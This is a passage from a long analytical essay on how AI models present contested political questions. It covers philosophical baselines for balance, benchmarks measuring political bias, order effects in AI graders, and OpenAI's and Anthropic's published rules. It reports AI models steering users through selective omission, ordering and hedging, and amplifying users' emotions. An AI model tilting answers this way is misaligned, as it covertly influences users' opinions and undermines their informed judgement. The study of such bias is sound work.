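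Giving each side equal space has a milder version of the same problem. In a footnote, Boykoff and Boykoff point out that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than old ideas that support the status quo, so equal time favours views that people can easily digest. In the flood example, everyone knows what a wall does, but an assistant would need to explain where the displaced families would live and who would pay them. Giving each option 100 words might therefore help the wall more than the plan to move the houses.

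One compromise is to guarantee each view a minimum length. If the flood answer gave each view 50 words and divided the other 150 in proportion to public support, the wall would get 140 words, the wetlands 95 and moving the houses 65. But the assistant would still have to decide which views qualify, because giving 50 words to every proposal ever made about the river would make the answer too long. Fisher and colleagues describe the same difficulty with "reasonable" viewpoints, a word they take from the philosopher John Rawls, who left it vague on purpose.

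Experts can also be wrong as a group, and a rule based on expert opinion would then help preserve their mistake. This risk seems smaller than with public opinion, because specialists examine evidence for a living and can publish results that overturn a consensus. It is a better reason to report how certain the experts are than to give every dissenter equal space.

### Descriptions that each side would accept

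Another baseline is whether each side would recognise its own view, regardless of word counts. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the "ideological Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. Someone passes Caplan's version if they can explain an opposing view so well that judges can't tell them from a person who holds it.

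To apply this to the flood answer, a developer could mix the assistant's paragraph about moving the houses with three paragraphs by people who favour moving them. Other supporters of the plan would then try to pick out the assistant's. If they chose it only about a quarter of the time, as they would by guessing, the paragraph would pass.

This test can reveal problems that word counts don't. Many opponents of the tax would notice at once that OpenAI's sample reply leaves out their moral case. The test would also discourage wording that one side finds insulting.

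However, it doesn't address how much space each side gets or which comes first. An answer could describe three sides perfectly but give them 250, 30 and 20 words. It is also unclear who should speak for a side. Some people oppose a tax on the rich because they expect it to slow growth, and others because they regard it as theft. Each group might reject the other's paragraph.

Acceptance can conflict with accuracy too. Someone who denies that humans are warming the planet may accept a description of their view as fair only if it includes claims that the evidence contradicts. The assistant could attribute those claims and add a correction, but then the description would no longer read as if a believer had written it. Caplan's test therefore suits disagreements about values better than disagreements about facts. Under a related standard, maximum equal approval, the two sides judge the whole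 reply instead of only their own part of it.

### If moral claims express attitudes

These baselines all depend on an assistant being able to report a moral argument without pushing the reader to accept it. One family of theories in moral philosophy gives some reason to doubt that this is possible.

Moral realists believe that moral claims describe facts. For them, "taxing the rich is unfair" is true or false, just as "the tax would raise £5 billion" is, though harder to check. Expressivists believe that a moral claim expresses an attitude, such as disapproval of the tax, rather than describing a fact.

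The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed an early version of this view in the 1930s and 1940s. He suggested that "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". Because of the second half, a moral claim is also an attempt to influence the listener. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he argued that any factual statement can be a reason for a moral judgement if the speaker thinks it likely to change someone's attitude. The reason supports the judgement psychologically, not logically.

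If Stevenson was right, the moral arguments an assistant lists for and against a tax are statements that tend to change people's attitudes. The "strongest" arguments would be the ones most likely to do so, which is close to how Chong and Druckman measured strength in their framing experiments. Neutrality could then only mean that the two sides' arguments are equally persuasive, which may be true for one reader and not for another. Whether one argument ought to persuade readers more would be another moral question, and the assistant's answer could only express another attitude.

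Later expressivists have tried to leave more room for good and bad reasoning. Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, calls his version "quasi-realism" and argues that people who start from attitudes can still talk sensibly about moral truth and moral mistakes. They can call an attitude ignorant or callous, and think some ways of changing it are better than others. On this view, an assistant can still say that slavery is wrong, and a developer can still object to an answer that influences readers by frightening them.

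The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that calling something rational or wrong expresses acceptance of a set of norms, and that a sincere speaker also demands that the listener accept the claim. He contrasted this demand with Socratic influence, in which someone's questions lead people to a conclusion they accept by their own standards. A balanced answer that attributes every argument to the people who make it seems closer to Socratic influence, since the assistant doesn't ask readers to accept either side's claims on its authority.

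The obvious reply to the worry about influence is that reporting an argument differs from endorsing it. "Opponents believe that the tax is unfair" is a claim about opponents, and it can be true even if the tax is fair. Expressivists need this distinction too. In 1965 the British philosopher Peter Geach pointed to sentences like "If stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong", which a person can say without condemning stealing. Expressivists agree, though they have struggled ever since to explain what "wrong" means in such sentences.

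The distinction shows that the assistant has not expressed an attitude towards the tax, but the reader's attitude may still change. Someone who has never thought of the tax as a punishment for success may start to do so after reading that opponents see it that way. Stevenson also thought that some words carry emotional force of their own, so "death tax" might keep some of its effect even in quotation marks. A researcher could measure how much attribution helps by comparing two replies that differ only in whether the assistant attributes the moral claims to each side or makes them itself.

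Expressivists can agree with realists about how far moral arguments move readers, but the two theories disagree about when that influence is a problem. For a realist, a moral argument can be evidence, so a reader who changes their mind after meeting a sound argument for the first time has learned something, like the resident who finds out a missing fact about the congestion charge. On this view, an arrangement is at fault when it hides a sound argument or makes a poor one look good. Giving two moral positions equal room could then be false balance, as most people would accept about a reply that gave half its words to the case for slavery.

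A realist, however, has no equivalent of the climate panel to consult on the moral questions raised by taxes or euthanasia. Moral philosophers disagree, and people dispute whether they are better judges of these questions than anyone else. A realist developer might therefore adopt the same rules for moral arguments as a developer who agreed with Stevenson, such as equal room and descriptions that each side would accept. The follower of Stevenson would choose these rules out of a belief that there is no moral fact for the answer to get right, while the realist would choose them because there is no agreed way to find out what the moral facts are.

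## How is balance measured, and how do current assistants score?

A developer that has chosen a standard of balance, such as equal space for each side, must check whether its assistant meets that standard across thousands of replies. Since 2025, AI companies and university researchers have published several tests for this. The tests define balance differently, and none measures whether readers changed their minds.

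OpenAI's sample reply on taxing the wealthy and the reversed version are a useful test case because each puts a different side first and gives a fairness argument only to that side. A test that can detect residual steering would distinguish the two replies.

### Opposite requests, compared

Anthropic has assessed political bias in each of its models since February 2025 with paired prompts, a test that sends a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the two replies. One request might ask about the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other about the Republicans'. In November 2025 the company published an automated version with 1,350 pairs, spread over 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. One of the models under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also did the grading, using three criteria:

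- Even-handedness: whether the two replies match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
- Opposing perspectives: whether the replies acknowledge the other side, for example through caveats or sentences with "however" and "although".
- Refusals: whether the model declines a request.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
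|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and the top-scoring model, Gemini, ran without one. Claude's system prompt tells it to be even-handed about politics, and Anthropic says such prompts can change the results appreciably.

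Newer Claude models score about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can no longer show much improvement.

Scores also depend on how strict the criteria are. Anthropic explains that models would rarely pass if it required words like "although" to appear in the same position in both replies, and that it would miss more persuasive wording on one side if it checked only for similar length. It chose criteria in between, so a score of 95% means that a model nearly always meets a moderately demanding standard. Slightly different criteria could have produced a much lower score.

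The larger problem for balanced answers is that the test compares two replies with each other, so it can't detect a tilt that both share. If one user asked whether taxes on the wealthy should go up and another asked whether they should go down, an assistant could send both of them OpenAI's sample reply, which puts the supporters first and leaves out the opponents' moral case. The two replies would have identical depth, engagement and evidence, so the pair would probably pass on even-handedness. It would be just as likely to pass if both users got the reversed version.

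The criterion on opposing perspectives checks only whether each reply acknowledges the other side, and both tax replies do. Paired prompts are better at detecting a model that writes a good essay for one party and a poor one for the other. That fault is relevant to someone who wants help with a speech, but a high score gives little reassurance to someone who wants an overview of the tax debate.

### One reply at a time

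OpenAI's test is more relevant to balanced answers because it grades each reply on its own. The version published in October 2025 has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about the Mexican border, for example, is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 scores each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), checking for five kinds of bias that OpenAI defined, including asymmetric coverage.

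In OpenAI's tests of its own models, the worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions made replies less balanced than charged conservative ones did. The most common faults were stating an opinion, amplifying the user's emotional language and asymmetric coverage, which is the closest of the three to residual steering.

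OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies show any sign of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, 0.01% of all replies would be one in ten of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions, but it doesn't give the rate among political replies alone.

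A grader looking for asymmetric coverage might notice that each tax reply leaves out one side's moral case. It would have less reason to object to the order, because the definition doesn't mention order. The scale measures only the amount of bias, so two replies with equal and opposite tilts would get the same score. An average of 0.1 could come from a model that leans left half the time and right the other half, or from one that always leans the same way and so would push all its users in one direction.

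The grader may also miss its developer's own habits. OpenAI wrote reference replies as examples of the objectivity it wants and used them to check and refine the grader, though even these replies do not score zero. If they tend to open with the option that the question names, as several samples in the Model Spec do, the grader is unlikely to mark that as a fault.

The test also excludes replies that use web search, because separate systems find and choose the sources. The test therefore doesn't measure a major kind of selection.

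### Counting the views

Other researchers measure selection directly by counting how many views an answer includes. The Overton window is the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable to hold in public. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses "Overton pluralism" to mean that a model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question with no single correct one.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) quantified this idea in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* with the OvertonScore, the share of the viewpoints on a question that a model's reply represents. They tested eight models on 60 questions, using a study of 1,208 people representative of the American population. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, but by this measure its average reply still left out more than half of the views people hold.

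A low score is partly unavoidable. A 150-word reply cannot do justice to eight positions, and adding more always raises the OvertonScore, even if the reply becomes too long to read. The opposite failure is also possible, because a model could pad its answer with views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with a second measure, validity. If H is the set of viewpoints that people support and M is the set of viewpoints in the model's reply, then:

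- Coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|, the share of people's viewpoints that the reply includes.
- Validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|, the share of the reply's viewpoints that people actually hold.

In the town with the flooding river, residents favour a higher wall, restored wetlands or moving the houses. A reply that discusses the wall, the wetlands and a dam that nobody wants scores 2/3 on both coverage and validity. A reply that lists all three plans and seven invented ones scores 1 on coverage but 3/10 on validity.

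These measures can detect that a reply leaves something out, but not which side the omission favours. Suppose the reference set for the tax replies has four arguments: revenue and fairness for supporters, and economic harm and the right to keep one's earnings for opponents. OpenAI's reply omits only the argument about earnings, and the reversed version omits only the one about fairness. Both have a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 1, although their omissions favour opposite sides. To detect this, a researcher would have to calculate coverage separately for each side, which gives 2/2 for supporters and 1/2 for opponents in OpenAI's reply, and the reverse in the other. If the reference set contained only the two positions, for and against, both replies would score 1 on both measures.

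Neither formula accounts for order, because both use sets, which are unordered. The OvertonScore may pick up some differences in emphasis because it depends on people's ratings, for which Poole-Dayan and colleagues set a threshold of 4.0. A view that gets only a brief, grudging mention could miss that threshold.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between the OvertonScore and political neutrality, so replies that cover more views tend to score as less neutral. This may be because some replies avoid offending anyone by saying very little, while others add views mostly from one side. However, if the correlation compares the eight models with each other, it rests on only eight data points.

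Coverage also depends on what the user says. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a method that splits real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. Models included fewer of these claims once a user had revealed a belief. OpenAI similarly found that charged questions produce more bias. Scores from neutrally worded questions therefore probably overstate how balanced the answers are for people with strong opinions.

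### Approval from both sides

Researchers can let the two sides judge whole replies instead of relying on a grader or a list of viewpoints. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, the neutral reply is the one that the two sides approve most equally, among replies that cannot gain approval on one side without losing it on the other.

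The formal version uses s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) for the approval that each side gives to reply y when the question is x. P(x) is the Pareto frontier, which contains every reply that no other reply can beat with one side without doing worse with the other. The neutral reply, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

`y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y in P(x)`

If replies did not have to be on the frontier, one that both sides hated equally would count as neutral. If the frontier is continuous and includes replies that favor each side, both sides approve equally at exactly one point on it. Other ways of measuring the gap, such as a ratio, lead to the same point. In practice, researchers can only compare the replies they have tested.

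Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, they took 10 questions from Reddit, with wording that ranged from strongly for to strongly against. Five models answered each question in 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote three other replies to each question, one for each side and one balanced. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues, read one reply on each and said how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". They didn't know which model had written the reply.

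The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of the 20 issues on which each kind of reply came out as the neutral one.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Neutral reply on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
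| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Under this definition, a reply needs more than a small gap to count as neutral. On average, Grok's default replies had the same gap as the balanced replies, 0.01, but both sides liked the balanced replies better. Grok's replies reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues and were never the neutral choice.

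Four of the five default replies lean liberal, meaning liberals approved of them more than conservatives did. GPT-5.4 has the widest gap. But on school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, conservatives approved of most of the default replies more than liberals did. Grok's replies leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on taxing the wealthy, so its average gap is small even though its gaps on individual issues can be larger.

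On each side, people's approval of a balanced reply was only 0.06 lower than their approval of a reply arguing their own side's case. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant complained that there are "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

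The researchers controlled the arrangement of the balanced replies unusually closely. GPT-5.4 first wrote a one-sided case for each position, then condensed the two cases into paragraphs of equal length, placed between a short opening and a closing sentence about trade-offs. If the paragraphs took up different numbers of lines on the screen, the model had to try again. The "for" side came first in exactly half of the questions on each issue.

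That precaution stops order from favouring one side in the averages, but it doesn't measure the effect of order. Each question has only one balanced reply, so comparing the two orders would also mean comparing replies to different questions. The design would need every reply in both orders to show whether people approve more of an answer that puts their side first.

### What approval leaves out

A reply could score very well on approval and still favor one side. Stray and colleagues asked about each person's position only once, before the reply, so the results cannot show whether anyone's position changed. They also don't think a neutral assistant should leave every opinion unchanged. They argue that such an assistant would have to hide the information most likely to change a user's mind, and that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

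They also give a reason to expect approval to limit unfair influence. People should notice when an assistant presents their side's case weakly, and object to misleading arguments for the other side. A tilted reply would lose approval from the side it treats unfairly and move away from the neutral point. By this reasoning, opponents of the tax would mark down OpenAI's sample reply for omitting their moral case, and supporters would mark down the reversed version.

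This is plausible for people with firm views on familiar issues, which are the issues the study covers. It is less plausible for someone who has never thought about a subject and doesn't know that its best argument is missing. Readers may also not notice order and hedging. Feroz and Kunst's softened headlines weakened criticism of a Republican government, yet Republicans trusted them more and Democrats trusted them no less. If approval followed trust, the softened headlines would score better on maximum equal approval.

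Participants rated a reply that argued their own side as at least as fair as a balanced one. Their agreement that the reply was "fair" was lower for the balanced reply, but by 2% or less on average. Stray and colleagues also found that answers to all seven statements correlated strongly, and concluded that they measure one thing, approval shaped by ideology. This supports their use of a single approval score, but it also suggests that readers cannot easily separate whether a reply is fair from whether they like it.

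Researchers can instead ask readers which side a reply favours. Stray and colleagues describe a 2025 user study by Westwood and colleagues in which participants labelled whether replies favoured Democrats or Republicans. Stray and colleagues cite it among earlier findings that AI models have a liberal slant. Asking readers shows the direction of a slant, which OpenAI's scale does not. But a refusal can have no slant and still be useless, and party labels fit some issues badly. In the approval study, people's views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with their position on the main liberal-conservative axis. Readers can also judge only the slant they notice, and many participants missed the bias in Fisher, Feng and colleagues' chatbots.

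### Summaries compared with their sources

A news summary is easier to test than a balanced answer because the original article provides a baseline. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets. Each tool summarised every article, producing 41,331 summaries in total. A language model then labelled every article and summary for political slant and stance towards each party.

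The tools produced less slanted summaries for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and neutral summaries for 94.7% of neutral articles. On average, the original article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary. Most of the rest contained something that the article didn't mention, and 2.5% contradicted it.

But the tools did not soften every stance equally often.

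| Stance of the article | Articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

If someone read summaries of 100 articles favourable to Republicans and 100 hostile to them, about 59 summaries of the favourable articles would keep the original stance, compared with 77 of the hostile ones. Overall, the summaries would lean against Republicans, even though each change made a summary more neutral than its article. The gap appeared in all three browsers and was widest in Edge, which softened 53% of articles favourable to Republicans and 24% of hostile ones.

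After looking more closely at examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect differences in how articles express their stances. If favourable articles relied on admiring language and hostile ones on reported events, a summary that kept the events and dropped the adjectives would soften the favourable articles more. The unevenness would then not be a sign of partisan intent, but readers would still get an uneven mixture.

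The method detects the combined result of selection and emphasis and shows which way it leans, but it does not separate the two or measure order. It cannot be applied directly to the tax replies, because they summarise a public argument with no original text to compare them with.

### Can a model judge fairness?

Most of these tests use one model to judge another's replies, because having people read thousands of them is too slow and expensive. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed with each other only 85% of the time, so the company concluded that models are more consistent than people.

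When almost every pair passes, the agreement rate can be misleadingly high because graders will often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because models can make the same error, as those in Feroz and Kunst's study did with synonyms.

Graders also differ in how they judge emphasis, which matters most for the influence that balanced answers can still have. In an Anthropic appendix on a subsample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one answer was clearly more persuasive, with deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude marked the same pairs as uneven. The graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Whether a test detects that one answer is more persuasive may therefore depend on which company's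 model does the grading.

Order can sway the graders too. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models as judges of 15 legal disputes from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. They chose appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, so neither outcome was obviously right. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for each party. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, read both sides and picked a winner, then did so again with the order of the parties and their arguments swapped.

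The swap changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The table gives some of the results, with a range for models tested at two settings. The last column shows how often a judge gave its most common verdict on a case when it had no arguments to read.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Most common verdict without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 89–92% |
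| GPT-5.1 | 14–17% | 89–93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16–18% | 95–97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22–23% | 89–90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 88% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the main grader in Anthropic's paired prompts. A judge that gives its usual verdict 97% of the time would contradict itself in about 6% of repeated trials by chance alone, so most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 18% contradiction rate seems to have another cause. Order may not explain all of the rest, because reading two competing arguments might make a model less consistent whichever one comes first.

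Some judges consistently preferred one position. Suttle and Lillis count eight, but their figures show a statistically significant preference in only seven. Two of these favoured the party presented first and five favoured the party presented second. The large commercial models had no significant preference, so they changed their verdicts without reliably favouring either position. Averaged over many cases, these changes would mostly add noise, whereas a consistent preference would add bias. A developer who happened to show the grader the liberal reply first in every pair would mistake that bias for a property of the model under test. Grading each pair twice, with the replies swapped, would expose the problem.

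Picking a winner in a hard legal case is a different task from judging whether two essays are equally good, and order might matter less where the difference is obvious. An older experiment is closer to grading one balanced reply. In *On Psychology of AI* (January 2025), Hämäläinen had three models rate job candidates from 1 to 5 based on three positive and three negative adjectives. Each candidate appeared twice, once with the positive adjectives first and once with the negative ones first. GPT-4o gave both versions the same rating 67.5% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.5% and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 39.5%. When the ratings differed, all three usually gave the higher rating to the version that ended with the positive adjectives. The developers have since released newer models, but a grader's score for a balanced reply may still depend on which side comes last.

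Automated counts of viewpoints can also be wrong. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested models on counting the distinct opinions in a text, matching arguments to the opinions they support, and identifying the overall stance of a mixed passage. The models tended to count too many viewpoints and to misread concessions, such as a sentence that grants an opponent's point before rejecting it. Balanced answers often contain such sentences, so a grader that mistakes a concession for an endorsement could report a tilt that isn't there or miss a real one.

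A test of whether models follow written rules can also miss problems the rules don't mention. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether models follow their own developers' published guidelines. For each rule, GPT-4.1 generated test questions, and a model from the company answered them and then judged whether its own answers complied. Anthropic's models complied with Anthropic's rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's with OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's with Google's 64%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but the study also found a problem with the method. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed replies that explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it. Judges that apply rules this literally are unlikely to fail a balanced answer for its order unless the rule mentions order.

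## What do developers' rules say about selection, order and emphasis?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that cover most of the choices in a balanced answer, but neither has a rule about which side should come first. It is also unclear whether the rules apply when an answer unintentionally favors one side, because some concern the assistant's intent and others concern the content of its reply.

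### OpenAI's rules

In the "Don't have an agenda" rule of its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users, directly or indirectly, "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include hiding relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".

Under the rule "Assume an objective point of view", the assistant should "fairly describe significant views" on a topic with several perspectives, particularly those that reliable sources support. It should give the strongest arguments for every position, and give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". On sensitive topics, it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a source.

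The assistant "must never" pursue an agenda, but objectivity is a default that users and developers can turn off. They have to do so explicitly. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that defaults like objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who only sounds conservative should therefore get the same balance as one who sounds liberal.

A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models has more freedom. In one sample conversation, a developer has told the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the compliant reply begins with "No". OpenAI admits that the user may not know about this instruction. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where other companies' customisations must not introduce "biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions".

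### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic published a list of ideal behaviours for Claude in November 2025. On political questions, Claude should give balanced, accurate and comprehensive information and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually provide one that would pass the ideological Turing test. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, also calls for balanced information, neutral terms and the best case on request.

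Claude is only required to give the best case for a view "on request". Someone who asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up has not asked for the best case for either side, so Claude could give a weak version of one argument without breaking that rule. OpenAI's assistant is supposed to give the strongest arguments without being asked.

Anthropic also trains Claude on a set of character traits, rewarding replies that better match them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to acknowledge traditional values alongside progressive viewpoints when discussing social change. This second trait is a selection rule for one kind of topic, and it doesn't cover objections that are neither traditional nor progressive, such as the cost of a change.

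Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets other companies choose differently. The list covers Anthropic's own platforms, and companies that use Claude through its programming interface can give it a political perspective, within the usage policy.

### Each choice against the rules

The table sets each choice in a balanced answer against the three documents.

| Choice | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's post, November 2025 | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
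|---|---|---|---|
| Which views | Significant views, particularly those with reliable sources | Several perspectives where there is no consensus | Balanced information |
| Which facts | No concealing relevant facts or deliberately withholding important ones | Accuracy and comprehensiveness | No selective emphasis that creates a false impression |
| Order | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Length | In proportion to acceptance and evidence | "Equal depth", with no rule on length | No rule |
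| Strength | Strongest arguments for each position | Best case for most viewpoints, on request | Best case, on request |
| Wording | No subjective terms, except in quotations or with sources | Neutral terms where possible | Neutral terms |

Order is the only choice that none of the documents explicitly covers. OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage, for example, leaves it out. A developer could still argue that more general words cover order, since putting one side first is arguably a form of emphasis, and answers that always favour the same side by their order are arguably not fair descriptions.

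The omission also matters because OpenAI says that the Spec aims to be a complete list of the high-level policies relevant to evaluating its models. Leaving out order gives the company less reason to test for it, even if it may seem too small a detail for such a list.

The rules on wording discourage loaded terms but include little about attributing claims or how confidently to state them. OpenAI wants its assistant to be clear about uncertainty, so writing "may" where the evidence is weak follows its rules. But neither company has a rule that claims with similar support should get similar hedges, so the uneven hedges in OpenAI's tax reply don't clearly break any rule.

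### What the sample answers teach

The sample replies in the Model Spec could fill some of these gaps, because OpenAI intends them to demonstrate the desired style as well as to clarify a distinction. The compliant replies that set out two sides, on taxes, affirmative action and dog adoption, all start with the case in favour. In another sample, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and the assistant flips an imaginary coin that lands on "YES".

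A handful of samples can't show how ChatGPT orders its answers. But if OpenAI trained or graded a model on similar examples, the model could learn to put the side in favour first, even though nobody had written that rule.

The sample on dogs also shows that the rule on strongest arguments is hard to follow. A user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The compliant reply has 36 words on adoption and 45 on breeders, then a closing paragraph that recommends each option to a different kind of owner. It says adoption "can save a life", but the only drawback it gives for breeders is the price. The objection that some commercial breeders put profit before animal welfare appears only in the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation.

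OpenAI has good reason to class that reply as a violation, since it argues for adoption throughout. Its note warns that an "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people with valid reasons for choosing a breeder. But the compliant reply removes the moral argument along with the moralising, partly by using the phrase "reputable breeder", which implicitly excludes the breeders critics have in mind.

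In another pair of sample replies, OpenAI treats emphasis as a fault in itself. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The compliant reply says "Absolutely!" and mentions honouring history. The violating reply also accepts celebration, but keeps returning to the nation's failings and to activism. OpenAI objects to its "heavy-handed emphasis", which a reader can check from the text without knowing why the model wrote it.

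A sample on the jirga, a traditional council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, is subtler. The compliant reply describes what people value about jirgas, mentions criticism of some of their rulings, and ends by saying that they remain important to many communities. This follows from another of OpenAI's rules, that the assistant should present less mainstream traditions respectfully and in their cultural context. That aim is reasonable, but OpenAI is still approving an arrangement that favours one side, because the reply begins and ends with points in the jirga's favour.

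### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's summaries of its first two revisions after October 2025 dealt mainly with teenagers. OpenAI says the August 2026 revision also clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. This could affect which facts appear in an answer to a loaded question, such as one that assumes a wealth tax always fails.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

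Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remained one of the firmer defaults. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a new example in which users who have said they are committed Democrats ask about a Supreme Court ruling. The model should give them both sides' arguments unless they explicitly request a partisan view.

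That example strengthens the rule on selection by showing that a model shouldn't leave out the other side to flatter a user whose politics it knows. It doesn't specify which side's arguments the Democrats should read first, or how much space each side should get.

OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance. According to Infobae, OpenAI reasoned that the style of a reply should suit the individual user, as judged from their feedback and context. But length and order affect balance as well as style. If a user often complains that replies are too long, the assistant can shorten every paragraph of a balanced answer, or it can drop the last argument from whichever side comes second. Both respond to the user's style preference, but dropping the argument also tilts the answer.

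The new value of human agency could apply more directly to influence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". This describes a result for the user, regardless of the model's aim.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage in which OpenAI says the model can raise relevant information and "overlooked consequences" to help users reflect. This is straightforward when a user wants help with an angry email, but on a contested political question the model would have to choose which side's overlooked consequences to raise.

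His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The Supreme Court example seems open to this objection, because the hard part of writing a balanced answer comes after deciding to include both sides.

The release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions changes in "some behavioral defaults" but does not mention the clauses on strongest arguments or proportional attention. Releasebot, which collects OpenAI's announcements, lists no further revision up to 17 November 2026. OpenAI cautions that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

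### Clauses that conflict

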